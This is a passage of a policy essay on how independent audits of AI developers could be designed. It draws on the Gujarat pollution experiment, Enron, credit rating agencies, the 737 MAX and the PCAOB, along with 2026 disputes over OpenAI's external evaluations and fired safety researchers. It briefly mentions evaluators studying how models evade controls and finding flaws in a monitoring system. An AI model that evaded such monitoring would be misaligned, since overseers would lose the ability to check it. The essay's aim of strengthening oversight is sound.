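A separate part of the experiment doubled government inspections at some plants, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest this was because any penalty was still several steps away from the inspection. Simply sending more auditors to AI developers might have equally little effect.

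The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. A government that copied only the central fund might benefit much less. A pollution reading is also easier to re-check than a judgement about whether a developer could keep out a criminal gang. But a second team could repeat the query on Fenwick's former employees, or try the shared password, and a regulator could then compare its results with the first team's.

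### Enron, credit ratings and the 737 MAX

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in outside partnerships. It had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the 2000 audit and another $27 million for other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

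In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl doubts that the fear of losing its reputation is enough to keep an auditor honest. Since Andersen's collapse, he argues, governments have avoided destroying another large accounting firm for fear of leaving too few. He gives the example of an accounting firm that audited FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and was fined just $745,000.

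His main example is the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into investments and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. If an analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank could take the bundle to a more lenient competitor, and the agency would lose the business at once. Penalties for being too lenient came only years later. Standard & Poor's, for example, agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims over its pre-crisis ratings.

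Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues support this account. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged these investments more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

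The Boeing 737 MAX case is different because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, had long let selected Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. A new flight-control program could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and it contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the program. Congressional investigators published an internal survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of the responding employees who did this certification work said they felt undue pressure.

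Paying these employees from a central fund would have solved only part of the problem, because the FAA also relied on Boeing for technical knowledge. An AI regulator without its own specialists would similarly rely on the developers it regulates.

### Inspecting the auditors

Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now chooses the audit firm, rather than the managers. The firm can't sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits or run that company's internal audit, and the partner in charge must hand over to another partner after five years. Three former SEC chairmen also testified that companies should have to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

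The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines them. It gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, so the audited companies pay for the inspectors but can't choose them. The SEC (2026) set the fee at $306.0 million for the year and approved a total budget of $362.1 million.

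PCAOB inspectors visit the largest firms every year and most others every three years. They select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. If it didn't, they record a Part I.A deficiency, though the company's accounts may still be correct. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest deficiency rates, and Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives those for 2023.

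| Share of inspected audits with a deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26 per cent | 20 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Six largest US firms | 34 per cent | 26 per cent | 13 per cent |
| All inspected firms | 46 per cent | 38 per cent | 23 per cent |

Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, so the rates overstate how common such failures are. The rates still show that qualified auditors working under detailed standards often reach conclusions without enough evidence. Inspectors found faults in an even higher share of broker audits, 66 per cent of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

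It is unclear how much of the recent improvement is real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent in 2025. It was 8 per cent. EY's rate fell from 37 per cent to 5 per cent in two years. The article speculates that the PCAOB's board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings. The law keeps the process confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the auditors improved or the inspectors became more lenient. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the PCAOB was still working out what had produced the results.

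The PCAOB has also lost some of its power and independence. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. Logothetis spent forty years at EY, one of the firms he now oversees, according to the SEC (2026). The PCAOB and the SEC brought 39 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than the year before (The Brattle Group, *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover*, 2026).

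The PCAOB has proposed no longer requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that a new SEC group may become the main enforcer against auditors. However, the PCAOB is still reorganising its own enforcement staff. In November it set up five specialised units, including the Super Intelligence Unit, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026).

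An inspector of AI auditors could lose its independence in the same way if the government of the day controlled its budget and appointments. Funding it through a fee fixed by law and giving its board members long terms would help, though Congress could still change the law.

### Who could audit an AI developer?

No existing group has everything the job requires.

| | Main strength | Capacity in 2026 | Who pays | How a developer could apply pressure |
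|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Public authority, knowledge of how hostile states attack | An early draft of the House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI | Taxpayers | Lobbying, or refusing voluntary access |
| Specialist evaluators, mostly non-profits | Knowledge of how models behave and evade controls | Six METR staff at Anthropic, six Apollo staff at OpenAI | Donors, and developers in some cases | Restricting access or publication |
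| Accounting and security firms | Experience with evidence, controls and penetration tests | Large workforces, but few frontier AI specialists | The developer | Hiring another firm |
| Licensed private verifiers | Would depend on the licence | California has until 2028 to certify the first ones | The developer | Choosing a more lenient verifier |
| Internal audit team | Knowledge of the company, access all year | As many people as the company provides | The developer | Pay, promotion or dismissal |

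Government institutes don't need to win a developer's business, though they compete with developers for staff. The UK has still built a sizeable team at its AI Security Institute, which has said it has more than 100 technical staff. In the US, a company that disliked CAISI's conclusions could stop cooperating unless Congress gave CAISI a right of access.

Specialist evaluators know the most about AI, but they are few. Apollo is sending its six people to OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years of work, or about 3,600 hours. At Vogtle Unit 3, the NRC spent 34,400 hours on direct inspection alone. Inspecting a reactor over years of construction is a different job, but the comparison gives some idea of how little so few outsiders can examine at an AI company. In an earlier pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher for three weeks, according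 to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

An evaluator may also depend on a developer without taking its money. METR has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it can't do them unless the companies give it access. In the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. An evaluator that rejects such terms may be denied access.

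By early December 2026, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing publicly about the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI wasn't giving evaluators the access it had promised and had limited the assessment to part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, accused him of misrepresenting the initial access. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far and could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it's hard to judge who is right. Apollo could complain partly because it was free to speak, whereas an auditor that needed OpenAI's fees to survive might have kept quiet.

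Accounting and security firms already know how to test whether a company closes accounts on time, and the Big Four employ more than a million people worldwide. But the PCAOB inspects only their audits of public companies and brokers, not their SOC 2 reports. The firms may also miss threats specific to AI. Desai argues that neither technical evaluators nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. The accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, now offer a SOC 2 examination combined with technical tests repeated every quarter.

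A company's internal auditors can look at anything the board lets them see, throughout the year. In 2002, internal auditors at the telephone company WorldCom uncovered a $3.8 billion accounting fraud by defying senior managers. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed it. Internal auditors have more protection if a board committee, not the chief executive, decides their pay and whether to dismiss them. Even then, a regulator or the public has little reason to accept their word alone.

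### The October dispute at OpenAI

Outside auditors often learn where to look from employees, who may worry about losing their jobs. In early October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI, wrote in a public letter that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with independent safety organisations as they had before. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports Balesni's claim that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

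Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said in a post quoted by Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that talking to METR was part of his job. The letter added that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. The company also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it forgave mistakes made in good faith, and that it was completing contracts with outside assessors. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the statement.

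*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with that person. The researchers said they never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is correct.

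Auditors have good reason to want candid conversations with a developer's staff, but those conversations could reveal designs that the developer has good reason to protect. Anthropic deals with this partly by telling employees to share information with METR except in listed categories. If a law or audit contract included a similar list and protected employees who followed it, researchers would know before a conversation what they could safely say.

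### Would licensed verifiers compete to be lenient?

Some policy researchers want private companies to do most of the checking under government licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version in 2023, and the non-profit Fathom promotes a similar one. As Scholl describes it, the government would set safety outcomes and license verification organisations to check that developers achieve them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those certified by one of these organisations would get some protection from lawsuits. An organisation whose clients failed to achieve the outcomes could lose its licence.

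Supporters expect the organisations to compete by inventing better tests, which a government agency might be slow to do. Freedman also argues that the arrangement would separate technical facts from political decisions about what to do with them. Scholl answers that facts don't protect a subject from politics, and gives vaccines as an example.

His stronger objection is that verifiers would compete for developers' business by being quick and cheap, and would check only the minimum the government required. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because she doesn't want it to burn down, but a company buying an AI model may prefer one with fewer restrictions, since other people would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe. The threat of losing a licence might not help much, because the rating agencies earned money for years before they faced consequences for their mistakes. In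 Hadfield and Clark's version, the verifier could also penalize a developer, but it might hesitate to punish a paying client.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl says it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to keep some of that competition, since auditors there couldn't compete for clients but could earn more by being accurate, which requires someone to measure accuracy. For security, a regulator could have Fenwick leave open an account for a fictitious former employee and see whether the verifier finds it, much as the card industry tests its scanning companies on sites with known flaws. Nobody can stage a catastrophe to test a verifier's judgement about extreme risks, so Scholl's objection is harder to answer there.

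### Paying for an audit without choosing the auditor

A central fund for security audits would be cheap. Khan counted roughly five frontier developers in the United States, and Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderate audit (AAL-2) at $1 million or more. Auditing each developer once a year would therefore cost at least $5 million. Even at $5 million per audit, the $25 million total would be less than a tenth of the fee that funds the PCAOB. Developers could pay in proportion to their revenue, so that a new company would owe less than an established one.

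Finding enough auditors to assign would be harder. A regulator would have to exclude any firm that had recently advised Fenwick or helped to design its controls, and perhaps any whose staff lacked security clearances. That might leave only two or three firms, and random assignment would then make little difference. Changing auditors every year would also waste what they had learned about the company. The regulator could instead assign a firm for three years, during which Fenwick couldn't dismiss it without the regulator's consent.

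With five audits a year, re-checking one in five would leave four developers' auditors unexamined. A second team could instead repeat a small part of every audit, such as one log query and one attempted break-in, without telling the first auditor in advance which parts it would repeat.
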